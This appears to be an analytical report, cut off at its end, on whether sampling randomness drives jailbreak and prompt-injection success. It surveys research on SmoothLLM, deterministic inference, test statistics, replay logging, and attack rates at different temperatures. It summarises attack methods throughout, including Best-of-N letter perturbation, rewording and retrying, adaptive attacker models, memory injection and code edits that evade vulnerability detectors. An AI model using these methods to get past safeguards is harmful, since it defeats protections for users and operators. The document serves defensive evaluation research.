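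SmoothLLM, which deals with generated text more directly, is a defence against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give answers its developers trained it to refuse. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes characters at random in each, and combines the model's responses. Its original certificate assumes that a jailbreak always fails once k or more characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this assumption rarely holds, because success rates fall gradually as more characters change. The proposed replacement assumes only that the attack fails with at least a certain probability, and takes its numbers from experiments with two known types of attack. This is more realistic, but the resulting bound depends on future attacks behaving like those two.

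### Why drawing tokens is different

Someone who blames randomness can reasonably object that in each of these counterexamples the designer chose the random draws to make a proof work, while nobody chose token sampling for that purpose. The bound in each counterexample holds over those chosen draws for every input.

The Miller-Rabin test and a language model agent differ in what an attacker can influence. An attacker can choose which composite number to submit to the test, but at most a quarter of the bases are misleading for any such number, so the chance that k independently drawn bases all mislead is at most 4^-k. An attacker who sends an email to an agent supplies part of the text from which the model computes its probabilities, and nobody has proved a useful limit of this kind for a bare language model.

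Repetition doesn't supply the missing limit either. Suppose an operator runs the model 101 times on each email and takes the action that most runs choose. If an email produces a harmful action on 1 per cent of runs, the vote makes that action extremely unlikely. If a more effective malicious email produces it on 60 per cent of runs, the vote raises its probability to about 98 per cent. Voting only helps to set a limit if the operator already knows that no email produces a harmful action on more than half of runs. The Miller-Rabin test has a further advantage because a single failed round proves that a number is composite, whereas no single run of a model proves that an email is malicious.

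The counterexamples refute the general claim about randomness, but they give no reason to trust token sampling. Guarantees for agents that keep sampling, such as probabilistic versions of noninterference, must base their bound on something other than the token probabilities.

### Random defences without a proof

Researchers have often added randomness to classifiers to confuse attackers, without proving any bound, and these defences have a poor record. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers from a leading machine learning conference. Attackers usually find harmful alterations by following the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. Seven of the nine defences depended on making the gradient hard to use. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these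 completely and the seventh partly.

Randomness misled the people who tested two of the defeated defences. One defence switched off neurons at random while the network processed an image. Its developers had tested it with an attack that took a single step along a single gradient, which is a poor guide when the gradient differs on every run. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at each step and reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero. The other defence resized and padded each image at random. Its developers reported an accuracy of 32.8 per cent under their strongest attack, and dismissed as computationally impossible a stronger attack that covered many more of the random choices. Athalye and colleagues made it possible by averaging over the random choices, and accuracy again fell to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times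 out of ten.

In both cases the noise had defeated weak attacks, and the developers mistook this for robustness. Athalye and colleagues published five warning signs of the problem, which other researchers then adopted as a test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can pass this test and still have the problem. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concludes that defences rarely benefit from randomness unless there is a principled reason for including it.

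*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured what randomness contributes by comparing three random defences for image classifiers with deterministic versions of them. The deterministic versions reset the random number generator before every prediction, so the noise was always the same. For randomized smoothing, the two versions resisted attack equally well once each prediction used about five noisy copies of the image, far fewer than the usual 100. A defence that nudges noisy images back towards realistic ones also did about equally well in both versions. The third defence, which removes noise with an image-generating model, kept 67 per cent accuracy under attack with fixed noise and 88 per cent with fresh noise, but rotating among three fixed noise patterns closed the gap.

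Fresh noise also helped attackers who tried again, because even a rare mistake becomes likely over enough attempts. With fixed noise, the same image always gets the same result. Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness in defences where possible. Their argument about repetition applies to attackers who resubmit the same image, and they acknowledge that randomness has helped against attackers who cannot see inside the model and instead query it to search for new images.

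Randomized smoothing loses its certificate when the noise is fixed, as Lucas and colleagues point out, because the certificate requires a fair random sample of the noise around each image. If the noise is always the same and the attacker knows it, the attacker can tailor an image to those particular patterns, and the estimate of p_A is no longer valid. In their experiments, however, attackers who knew the noise did essentially no better, and the deterministic version was about as hard to attack as the random one despite having no guarantee.

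## Can an agent be made deterministic, and what does that gain?

Setting the temperature to zero isn't enough to make an agent repeatable on most servers, where identical requests can still get different answers. The remaining variation is numerical nondeterminism, which starts with the way computers round numbers when they add them.

### Why temperature zero still gives different answers

Computers store a language model's numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the total can depend on the order of the additions. If a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 again changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Many models run in a 16-bit format that is slightly less precise than this. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by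 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, a program added the same eight numbers in different orders and got 102 different totals.

Thinking Machines Lab attributes the changes in the order of addition to the server's other users. A common explanation is that graphics processors (GPUs) do many additions at once, and whichever finishes first goes into the total first, but when the lab multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, the results were identical to the last bit. A server processes requests from many people together in a batch. If the batch is large, each of the processor's cores can do all the additions for its own share of the requests. If the batch is small, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then combines the partial totals, which changes the order of addition. The server would give the same answers if it received exactly the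 same batch again, but a user controls only one request and cannot see the others.

The differences are tiny and usually have no effect, because the most likely token stays the same. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a recipe that "calls for sugar, flour, and", where "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A slight change in rounding can reverse the order, so that greedy decoding picks "butter", and the rest of the text may then be quite different.

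Thinking Machines Lab measured how often this happens by giving a large model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Starting at the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

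The company then replaced the routines responsible with batch-invariant ones, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, when several cores share a sum of 1,000 terms, ordinary software splits it according to the load, perhaps into four pieces of 250. The batch-invariant routine always uses pieces of 256 terms and puts the remaining 232 in a last piece. With these routines, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement.

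### Making the server deterministic

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to SGLang, an open-source program for running models, in the same month. But according to *LLM-42* (2026), a single request for deterministic output can force a whole batch through the slower routines and cut its throughput by 56 per cent. This may be why companies have mostly kept deterministic serving for debugging and verification. *LLM-42* proposes generating tokens with the fast routines and verifying them afterwards. *CoRun* (2026) keeps most of the fast routines and pads batches to the same shape, since most routines then give a token the same result anywhere in a batch. *Detent* (November 2026) presents batch-invariant serving at close to normal speed.

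Batch-invariant arithmetic isn't enough. *Vosti* (2026) points out that the server's scheduler and cache determine which tokens and stored results the arithmetic routines receive, so these must be consistent too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the GPUs can also change the answers significantly. The problem was worst for reasoning models, whose long chains of intermediate steps give an early rounding difference more text in which to grow.

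An operator who controls the hardware and software can therefore make a model deterministic at moderate cost. Most customers of a commercial service cannot, because the provider decides how to batch requests and may update the model without notice. Joshi and colleagues note that OpenAI lets customers set a seed, the number that starts the random number generator, but promises only "mostly consistent" results.

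In the notation M(x, r), the batch acts as a hidden part of r. It follows no known probability distribution, and outsiders can influence it by sending their own requests. A guarantee can average over fair random draws, but it would have to hold for every batch that might occur. Batch-invariant serving avoids this problem by making the output independent of the batch.

An operator can also get repeatable output without greedy decoding, by sampling with a fixed seed. Hydari and Iqbal provide a script that loads two copies of GPT-2, a small older model, and starts both with the same seed on an ordinary processor. Both copies draw every token at random from the 50 most likely, but they should still produce the same text. Fixing the seed can be valuable because greedy decoding sometimes makes agents less capable. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested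 coding agents on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. An agent using DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 per cent of them on average with ordinary sampling, but 20.4 per cent at temperature zero. For another model, Devstral-2, the difference was not significant.

### A deterministic model in a changing world

Bjarnason and colleagues ran each problem ten times with each combination of model, agent program and temperature setting, for a total of 60,000 runs. At temperature zero, the score of one agent built on Qwen3-32B ranged from 19.8 to 25.2 per cent between runs. Scores did not vary less at temperature zero than with sampling for any combination of model and agent program. Pairs of runs on the same problem often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens and went on to try different solutions. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the variation at temperature zero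 to the software that runs the models and to the agents' environments, but they did not measure how much each contributes.

Deterministic serving would remove only the first of these. Hydari and Iqbal list the other sources of variation in an agent. Web pages, databases and files change, as do the date and time, and a tool may time out and send the program down a fallback path. The agent's memory also grows, so the program assembles a different prompt the next time. Suppose an agent with a deterministic model reads an email on Monday and again on Tuesday. On Tuesday its prompt may contain a new date, a record of Monday's conversation and different search results, so it may reply differently even though nothing in the system was random.

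All of these belong to x, the input. The agent is still a fixed function, but it almost never receives exactly the same input twice. An attacker may also control some of the parts that change. For example, a malicious web page could show harmless text while a company tests its agent, then an injected instruction a week later. The test result would be correct and repeatable for the original page, but it wouldn't show how the agent responds to the injected instruction.

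### Does randomness make tests unreliable?

The randomness explanation rests partly on the claim that a test proves little if the agent may behave differently next time. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often models vary in whether they refuse the same harmful request. It tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, on 876 prompts. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, giving 70,080 answers in total. Another language model judged whether each answer refused, partly complied or fully complied.

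Between 18 and 28 per cent of prompts, depending on the model, received at least two different verdicts over the 20 runs. The table shows the share of prompts whose verdict changed when only the seed varied and the temperature stayed fixed.

| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
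| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 20.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.6% | 18.4% |

Seeds have no effect on greedy decoding, so the changes at temperature zero must have another cause. Larsen ran the models in batches without determinism settings and attributes the changes to numerical nondeterminism. Llama gave word-for-word identical answers across seeds for 73 per cent of the prompts, and Qwen 2.5 for only 18 per cent. When Llama's answers were identical, the judge's verdict changed in only 0.2 per cent of cases, and Larsen concludes that the changes at temperature zero come from the models and not the judge. This doesn't quite follow, because a judge that is consistent on identical texts can still give different verdicts on answers that differ only in wording. When Larsen counted only answers on which two judges agreed, the share of prompts with changing verdicts, over all temperatures, fell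 from 26.8 to 17.5 per cent, so some of the apparent instability probably comes from the judging.

Even so, the results support a modest version of the claim about testing. A single run at temperature zero matched the majority verdict of five runs for 97.7 per cent of prompts, compared with 94.2 per cent at temperature 1.0. The unstable prompts were mostly borderline cases. For Llama, verdicts were highly inconsistent for 89 per cent of requests involving copyrighted text and for none of the 15 prompts about self-harm. On average, random draws made no visible difference for about three quarters of prompts, which got the same verdict in all 20 runs. But 20 runs can easily miss rare failures. A prompt that produces a harmful answer 1 per cent of the time has an 82 per cent chance of producing none in 20 runs.

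Joshi and colleagues argue that greedy tests make this problem worse. If a model's most likely answer to a prompt is a refusal, a greedy test records no risk, even if 1 per cent of sampled answers would be harmful. Someone who draws 16 samples from such a model has a 15 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Using standard sets of harmful requests, Joshi and colleagues measured the share of prompts for which the single greedy answer was harmful and the share for which at least one of eight sampled answers was. The rates were 60 and 75 per cent for Phi-2, a small model with weak safeguards, and 3 and 28 per cent for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. For the DeepSeek model, about nine tenths of the prompts that could produce harm looked safe in the greedy test.

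Joshi and colleagues describe these results as coming from "our simulations", so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. The comparison also changes both the decoding method and the number of attempts, since it sets one greedy answer against eight sampled ones. If every prompt had the same chance of a harmful answer, a rate of 28 per cent over eight samples would correspond to only 4 per cent for a single sample, about the same as the greedy rate. If the risk is concentrated in a few prompts, the single-sample rate could be much higher. But they also report that for many models the rate starts near zero for one sample and rises steeply with more samples. Much of the hidden risk therefore seems to come from the extra attempts rather than from sampling itself.

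The argument is correct for a company that tests with greedy decoding and then sells a product that samples, because the test misses answers that customers will sometimes see. It doesn't apply in the same way if the product also uses greedy decoding on a deterministic server, because the unlikely harmful answer to that prompt will never appear. Sampling may still help in this case by revealing a harmful answer that is nearly as likely as the refusal. A slightly different prompt might make that answer the most likely one, and a greedy test wouldn't reveal this. A tester with access to the model's probabilities could also look for such near-ties directly.

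### What 300 clean runs prove

The value of determinism for testing can be calculated. Suppose a tester runs a sampling agent on one prompt n times, with independent draws and everything else reset between runs, and sees no failure. If the failure probability is q, the chance of this result is (1 − q)^n. The largest q that gives the result at least a 5 per cent chance is

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is very close to 3/n. For n = 300 it is 0.0099, so 300 clean runs show, with 95 per cent confidence, that this prompt fails at most about 1 per cent of the time. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the tester would need about three million runs. With a fully deterministic agent, a single run settles the matter.

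That greatly reduces the number of runs needed, but only for someone who cares about a particular prompt. A single run proves nothing about how the agent will behave on the next prompt, and there are far too many prompts to run them all.

Determinism doesn't help a tester estimate an agent's average failure rate. Suppose the tester draws 30,000 prompts at random from a collection, runs each one once and sees no failure. If the agent is deterministic, the tester can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that at most about 0.01 per cent of the prompts in the collection cause a failure. If the agent samples its outputs, the same limit applies to the average probability of failure. The tester doesn't have to repeat any prompt, because each run is an independent draw of both a prompt and a set of random numbers.

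For the sampling agent, an average failure rate of 0.01 per cent could mean that every prompt fails once in 10,000 runs, or that one prompt in 10,000 fails every time. For the deterministic agent, it can only mean the second. For both agents, a limit on the average failure rate doesn't cover a prompt that an attacker has specially written.

So randomness does make it harder to test a known prompt, but removing it would not extend the result to every x.

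### Replay and investigation

Determinism seems most useful after a failure, when an engineer wants to reproduce it, find its cause and check that a fix works. Joshi and colleagues oppose determinism as a general aim, but accept that it is essential for regression tests (which check that an old fault hasn't returned) and for investigations that need an exact replay.

However, an engineer can replay a run exactly without a deterministic model by recording it. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a system that does this. Developers mark every point where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses what to do next. The system saves the input and output at each point, and a replay returns the saved outputs without calling the model. Engineers can also run some steps live with new code while the rest come from the record. In one of the paper's six example incidents, an agent was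 asked for a trade worth about $1,000 but sold 1,000 shares worth about $190,000, because it mistook the dollar amount for a number of shares. The replay passes the saved order to a new version of the trading tool, and the test succeeds if the tool blocks it.

In 20 repetitions, the full replays never differed from the record. Chawla and Koul replaced the model with a simple simulation, so they tested the replay mechanism but not its use with a live model. A replay may still be wrong if a step depends on something outside the record, such as a clock or a database, or if developers forget to mark a step that can vary.

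They also made 192 small changes to the code of the repaired tools to see how many the tests would detect. The tests detected 51. No test based on the recordings could have detected 110 of the other 141, because those changes did not affect the tool's decision on the recorded input. None of the undetected changes let the recorded unsafe action through. Such a regression test is dependable for the one input that caused the incident but gives no assurance about other inputs, which is also true of a single run of a deterministic agent.

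Records also matter for audits. *NovaFabric* (2026) notes that a log anyone can edit is not evidence. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that stores a cryptographic hash of every prompt and response. A hash is a short code computed from the text, and it changes if anyone alters that text. The tool's developers chose hashes because they could not rely on different providers to reproduce the same output from the same seed. An auditor who has the original text can check it against the hash without running the model again.

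A recording cannot show how the model would have responded to a different input. An investigator may want to know whether the agent would still have leaked the data if one sentence in the email had been missing. With a deterministic model, the investigator deletes the sentence, supplies the recorded tool results and runs the model once. With a sampling model, the investigator has to run each version many times, since a difference between two single runs might be due to chance. Hydari and Iqbal recommend deterministic or seeded runs for this kind of diagnosis, but warn that they don't show how the agent will behave in use. The tool results also have to come from the record. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes using recorded results from running the old plan again on live systems, which gives different results because the world has changed.

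### An exploit that works every time

Repeatability helps attackers for the same reason it helps investigators. Joshi and colleagues warn that determinism makes an exploit reliable once someone has found it. An attacker with a copy of the agent can test each malicious email with a single run and discard the ones that fail. If the agent samples its outputs, an email that worked once might have succeeded by luck, so the attacker needs more runs to find out.

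Making agents deterministic could also increase the number of victims. Suppose an attacker sends an email with a 30 per cent chance of causing a leak to 10,000 people who use the same sampling agent. About 3,000 of the agents will leak data. If the agents are deterministic and receive exactly the same input, either all of them will leak or none will, and the attacker will choose an email that makes them all leak.

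But sampling gives little protection against an attacker who can try again, as Lucas and colleagues found with image classifiers. Larsen examined cases in which a model had fully complied with a harmful prompt at least once in 20 runs. In half of them, an attacker repeating the prompt would need no more than about two attempts on average to get a harmful answer. A deterministic model would give the same answer every time, so repeating the prompt would not help.

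A repeatable exploit also helps the defender. After changing the agent, an engineer can run the exploit once, instead of hundreds of times, to learn whether that exact attack still works. The attacker can respond by changing the exploit's wording.

In practice, any exploit will probably be less dependable than the argument implies, because two users' agents rarely receive exactly the same input. Their prompts contain different names, dates, memories and earlier messages. An email that always works on the attacker's own copy may therefore fail on a victim's agent, even if both are deterministic. How often it fails depends on how much the model's behaviour changes with these details.

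## Do attacks fail at temperature zero?

Testers sometimes see an injected instruction fail, then succeed when they submit the same text to the same application. Selvi (2024), writing for the security company NCC Group, describes such a case in *Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection*. Selvi contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, where the database engine is deterministic, and advises testers to submit the same text several times before deciding that an application is safe.

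Cases like this seem to support the claim that randomness makes attacks succeed, which predicts far fewer successes under greedy decoding.

### Repeating a prompt and rewording it

When one token determines whether an agent makes a harmful tool call or replies safely, greedy decoding always picks the more likely option. A harmful token with a probability of 0.3 therefore never appears, and one with a probability of 0.6 always does. The effect on the average attack success rate depends on how many attacks make the harmful token the more likely one.

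(This rule applies to tokens, not to whole behaviours. If a refusal can begin with only one token, which has a probability of 0.4, and compliance can begin with either of two tokens at 0.3 each, greedy decoding refuses even though the model would comply on 60 per cent of sampled runs.)

Most attackers can try more than once. As calculated earlier, a prompt that succeeds on 1 per cent of independent runs has a 63 per cent chance of working at least once in 100 tries, and a 95 per cent chance in 300. Under greedy decoding on a deterministic server, repeating a prompt gives the same answer, but the attacker can reword it. If 1 per cent of rewordings get a harmful greedy answer, and the attacker draws n of them independently, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^n, the same as for n repetitions with sampling. The variation now comes from the input x instead of the randomness r.

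Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, gives a formula that covers both kinds of retry. Take one harmful request, and let p be the probability that a particular rewording of it succeeds on a single run. The attacker draws N rewordings and runs each one M times. The probability of at least one success is

1 − (average of (1 − p)^M over all rewordings)^N

If every rewording has p = 0.01, this equals 1 − 0.99^(N × M), and repeating a prompt works as well as rewording it. If 1 per cent of rewordings always succeed and the others never do, the average is 0.99 for any M, so only the number of rewordings matters. Under greedy decoding, p is always 0 or 1, so M has no effect.

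The simple arithmetic assumes that tries are independent and all have the same chance of success, which can be far from true of real attacks. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) tested repeatedly sending plain harmful requests without rewording them. At temperature 1, a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B was harmful for 12 per cent of requests. If every request had a 12 per cent chance on each try, ten tries would succeed for 72 per cent of requests and 100 tries for nearly all. The actual rates were 31 per cent after ten tries, 56 per cent after 100 and 71 per cent after 1,000. Presumably some requests succeed easily and others almost never, so most of the extra tries are wasted. A single greedy answer was harmful for 16 per cent of requests, slightly more than a single sampled answer, so sampling helped the attacker here only through repetition.

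Rewordings may not be independent either. If 100 rewordings are so similar that the model treats them all alike, they count as one try. An attacker who learns from each refusal also makes the tries dependent, but may need far fewer of them than the formula predicts.

### Success rates at different temperatures

Most experiments that vary the temperature test jailbreaks, in which the attacker is the user, rather than instructions hidden in something an agent reads. These experiments are still relevant because in both cases the attacker is looking for text that gets the model to do what it should not.

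Attacks can succeed without sampling. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) ran three kinds of jailbreak against four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They always used greedy decoding, so no random draw contributed to any success. They tested each combination of model and attack on 60 harmful requests, and a separate model judged whether each answer was harmful. Success rates ranged from 5 to 80 per cent, with an overall rate of 39.6 per cent.

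Testing whether sampling would have raised the rates requires running the same attacks at several temperatures. Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) did this in *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, using 989 requests for help with misconduct such as money laundering and insurance fraud. They counted an attack as successful if at least two of three judge models found that the answer gave usable harmful instructions. The nine target models had a standing instruction to play an expert who explains financial crimes, which probably contributed to the high rates.

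| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 0, up to five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| domyn-small-9B | 87.9% | 88.3% | 88.7% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.5% | 88.7% | 89.1% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 59.4% | 59.6% | 61.1% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.7% | 85.5% | 84.2% | 98.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 85.9% | 86.3% | 86.4% | 98.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 87.4% | 89.8% | 90.1% | 98.6% |
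| Olmo-3-32B-Think | 91.7% | 92.2% | 94.2% | 98.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B | 53.3% | 53.6% | 53.9% | 95.9% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 79.1% | 84.1% | 82.5% | 98.9% |

For seven of the nine models, the attack success rate rose steadily with temperature, but only by 0.5 to 2.7 percentage points. It fell for Qwen3-8B and peaked at temperature 0.5 for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2. Dimino and colleagues conclude that more randomness significantly increases the likelihood of a jailbreak, which seems too strong. They give no error margins for these rates, and half a percentage point is only about five requests.

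The last column shows the results when another model acted as the attacker. It had up to five rounds, and after each refusal it read the judges' feedback and wrote a new question. The target model used greedy decoding throughout. For Nemotron-3-Nano, the adaptive attacker raised the success rate by 42.6 points, compared with 0.6 points from raising the temperature to 1. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the other conditions allowed only one attempt, but repeating the original question to a greedy model would have gained very little.

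In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) investigate why published jailbreaks often fail when someone tries them again. They tested four automated attacks on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. In one experiment, they took finished attack prompts and changed the target model's temperature. Success rates moved by at most 18 percentage points, in no consistent direction. In another, they changed the temperature while the attacks were still searching for prompts. This is the fairer test of whether temperature 0 protects a model, because the attacks could adapt to it. Success rates for the smaller models differed by at most 14 points, with no pattern. For the 70-billion-parameter model, they rose mildly with temperature, by up to 18 points.

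These results do not rule out a moderate effect. The main text describes a set of 10 prompts, although the appendix calculates error margins for 1,000. With 10 prompts and five random seeds, a success rate near 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Chance could therefore explain much of the variation and could also hide a real difference of several points.

Monteuuis and colleagues found a much larger effect from the temperature of the judge, the model that decides whether an answer is harmful. They often counted an attack as successful only if the judge called the answer harmful several times in a row. Raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 lowered the measured success rate by 15 to 54 points. The largest drop was for Crescendo, an attack that escalates over a conversation. Its success rate fell from 86 to 32 per cent when ten harmful verdicts were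 required. A judge that calls a borderline answer harmful 90 per cent of the time will do so ten times in a row only 35 per cent of the time. This effect does not depend on the target model's temperature, so an experiment that changes both temperatures together could show a large effect of randomness that comes entirely from the judge.

*Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (Sun, Oprea and Wong, 2026) tests attacks on language models that label program code as vulnerable or benign, which is close to a choice between two tokens. The attacker edits vulnerable code in ways that should not affect how it runs, for example by adding comments, until the model labels it benign. An attack counted as successful if the model had found the flaw in the original code and at least one of five kinds of edit hid it. Against GPT-4o, the success rate was 87.00 per cent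 at temperature zero and averaged 85.19 per cent over three runs at 0.7. Of the four kinds of edit with separate figures, two succeeded slightly more often at the higher temperature and two slightly less often.

Such a small difference suggests that GPT-4o was rarely undecided. If it had given the label "benign" a probability of 0.6 for every edited piece of code at temperature 1, each edit would have succeeded every time at temperature zero but only 64 per cent of the time at 0.7. The rates would stay this close if most probabilities were near 0 or 1, or if changes in opposite directions cancelled out. Sun and colleagues call the evasion "structural, not stochastic", which is a reasonable description of this one model.

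*Strong but Brittle* (2025) also found that temperature had little effect on attacks against models that reason about whether a request is safe before answering it. Between temperatures of 0 and 1.6, one attack's success rate stayed high, another's declined slightly and a third's fluctuated within a narrow range.

### How many tries an attacker needs

Sampling can help an attacker who retries, even if it leaves the average success rate unchanged. Suppose that under greedy decoding 10 of 100 harmful prompts always work and 90 never do, while at a high temperature each of the 100 works on 10 per cent of runs. With one try per prompt, the average success rate is 10 per cent in both cases. After 50 tries per prompt, the expected share of prompts that have worked at least once is still 10 per cent under greedy decoding, but more than 99 per cent at the high temperature.

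*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) found a similar pattern in Llama 2 13B Chat. The success rate of a single try hardly changed with the decoding settings, but at higher temperatures more prompts had a non-negligible chance of producing a harmful answer. An attacker who sampled repeatedly and kept the most harmful answer was therefore very successful. For the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, the single-try rate also rose noticeably with temperature.

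In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, the best-known experiment on repeated tries, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested commercial models that are now old. They made random changes to the letters and capitalisation of 159 harmful requests and submitted up to 10,000 versions of each. A request counted as broken if any answer gave the user relevant harmful information. At temperature 1, they broke 78 per cent of the requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 0.6 per cent when they sent each request once, unchanged.

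Hughes and colleagues also sent each unchanged request 500 times, to separate the effect of the changes from the effect of sampling. On GPT-4o at temperature 1, trying 500 altered versions succeeded for 56 per cent of requests, about 22 times as many as 500 repetitions. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet it succeeded for 68 per cent, 3.5 times as many. At temperature zero, repeating the unchanged request 500 times added almost no successes, as expected from the arithmetic. TechTalks' *Augmentation-based jailbreaking reveals critical flaws in AI models* (2024) reports that when the attacker altered the prompts, raising the temperature improved the success rate only slightly.

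Randomness did affect whether individual prompts worked. When Hughes and colleagues resubmitted the altered prompts that had succeeded, they got a harmful answer only about 20 per cent of the time. At temperature zero, each of these prompts tended either to work consistently or to fail consistently. Unreliable prompts were enough for the attack because it needed only one harmful answer to each request.

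Repeating an attack on a commercial service may have some use even at temperature zero. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless questions to two Claude models ten times each at that setting. Haiku 4.5 gave exactly matching answers 98.5 per cent of the time, but Sonnet 4.6 did so only 58.5 per cent of the time. A prompt that is very close to succeeding might therefore work on a later try because of numerical nondeterminism.

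It is less certain how quickly the number of tries needed grows as the temperature falls. Biroli fitted a formula for this to attacks on five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The attacks mostly used random noise to vary the prompts. For a typical request to Qwen2.5-3B, the fitted values imply that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the average chance of success per try by about 40 per cent. But at temperature zero, the formula gives every prompt a success rate of zero. Many jailbreaks succeed under greedy decoding, so the formula cannot hold for attacks in general all the way down to zero.

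In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) counted how many queries attackers needed to extract hidden instructions from seven models, jailbreak them or recover text they had been trained to forget. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 increased the number of queries. Kaneko and Baldwin attribute this to more predictable answers giving the attacker less information about what will work. For attacks that adapted to the model's answers, the number of queries was roughly inversely proportional to the information in each answer, measured in bits. Attacks that only paraphrased a request needed far more queries.

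The experiments did not include temperature zero, but an attacker could probably still get information from the model's answers at that setting. A greedy answer depends on the wording of the prompt, so the attacker can change the wording and learn from the result.

An attacker with a copy of the model can also choose the temperature for the search. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) samples many answers from the target model, picks one to aim for, then optimises a prompt to produce it. The attack uses a temperature of 2.0 because a higher temperature makes the answers more varied and reduces the number of rounds. Setting a product's temperature to zero does not prevent this kind of search on a copy, although a prompt found on the copy might not work on the product at temperature zero.

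### Tests on agents

There is very little evidence on temperature from agents themselves. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) tests an attack through an agent's memory, in which malicious text from an earlier session influences the agent's later choice of tools. Its main experiments use temperature zero, and another repeats the attack at 0.5 and 1.0 on agents built with LangChain, a widely used toolkit. The attack succeeded 100 per cent of the time at all three temperatures with GPT-5 mini, and at or near 100 per cent with two other models.

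Greedy decoding did not stop the attack, but the experiment is a weak test of whether temperature matters. A success rate of 100 per cent cannot rise, so the experiment could not have detected any benefit to the attacker from sampling. The GPT-5 mini comparison is also doubtful, because Sun and colleagues report that the service did not let them adjust that model's sampling settings. The three temperatures may therefore have been the same in practice.

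No published test seems to vary the temperature for the most common kind of prompt injection, in which the agent reads an instruction in an email or web page during a task. This gap is serious because an agent makes many choices in one run and each result affects the next. If an attack requires five successive choices in the attacker's favour, each with a probability of 0.8, it succeeds on 33 per cent of sampled runs. Under greedy decoding it succeeds every time, provided that the model makes each choice with a single token. Jailbreak experiments that are based on one answer could easily miss this effect.

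*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) tested several phrasings of an injected instruction on agents and found that the choice significantly affected the success rate. An attacker who picked the most effective phrasing for each task did better than one who always used the same phrasing. An attacker could still choose among phrasings if the agent used greedy decoding.

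Setting the temperature to zero does not ensure that every input is safe. Park and colleagues and Dimino and colleagues tested 13 models between them with greedy decoding, and found successful attacks on all 13. A temperature of zero could still help an operator whose attackers can only resend a fixed text, if the greedy response to that text is safe. It would also change how many tries other attackers need, and might raise or lower the average attack success rate by a few points.

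## Why do deterministic models fail on slightly changed inputs?

Jailbreaks that succeed at temperature zero show that a model can be attacked without sampling. Image classifiers are a clearer example because an ordinary classifier never samples. It scores each class and returns the one with the highest score, so the same image always gets the same label. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could reliably make such classifiers fail by altering images very slightly. In some collections of photographs, people could not see the changes. Several classifiers with different designs or training data often misclassified the same altered image.

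### How tiny changes add up

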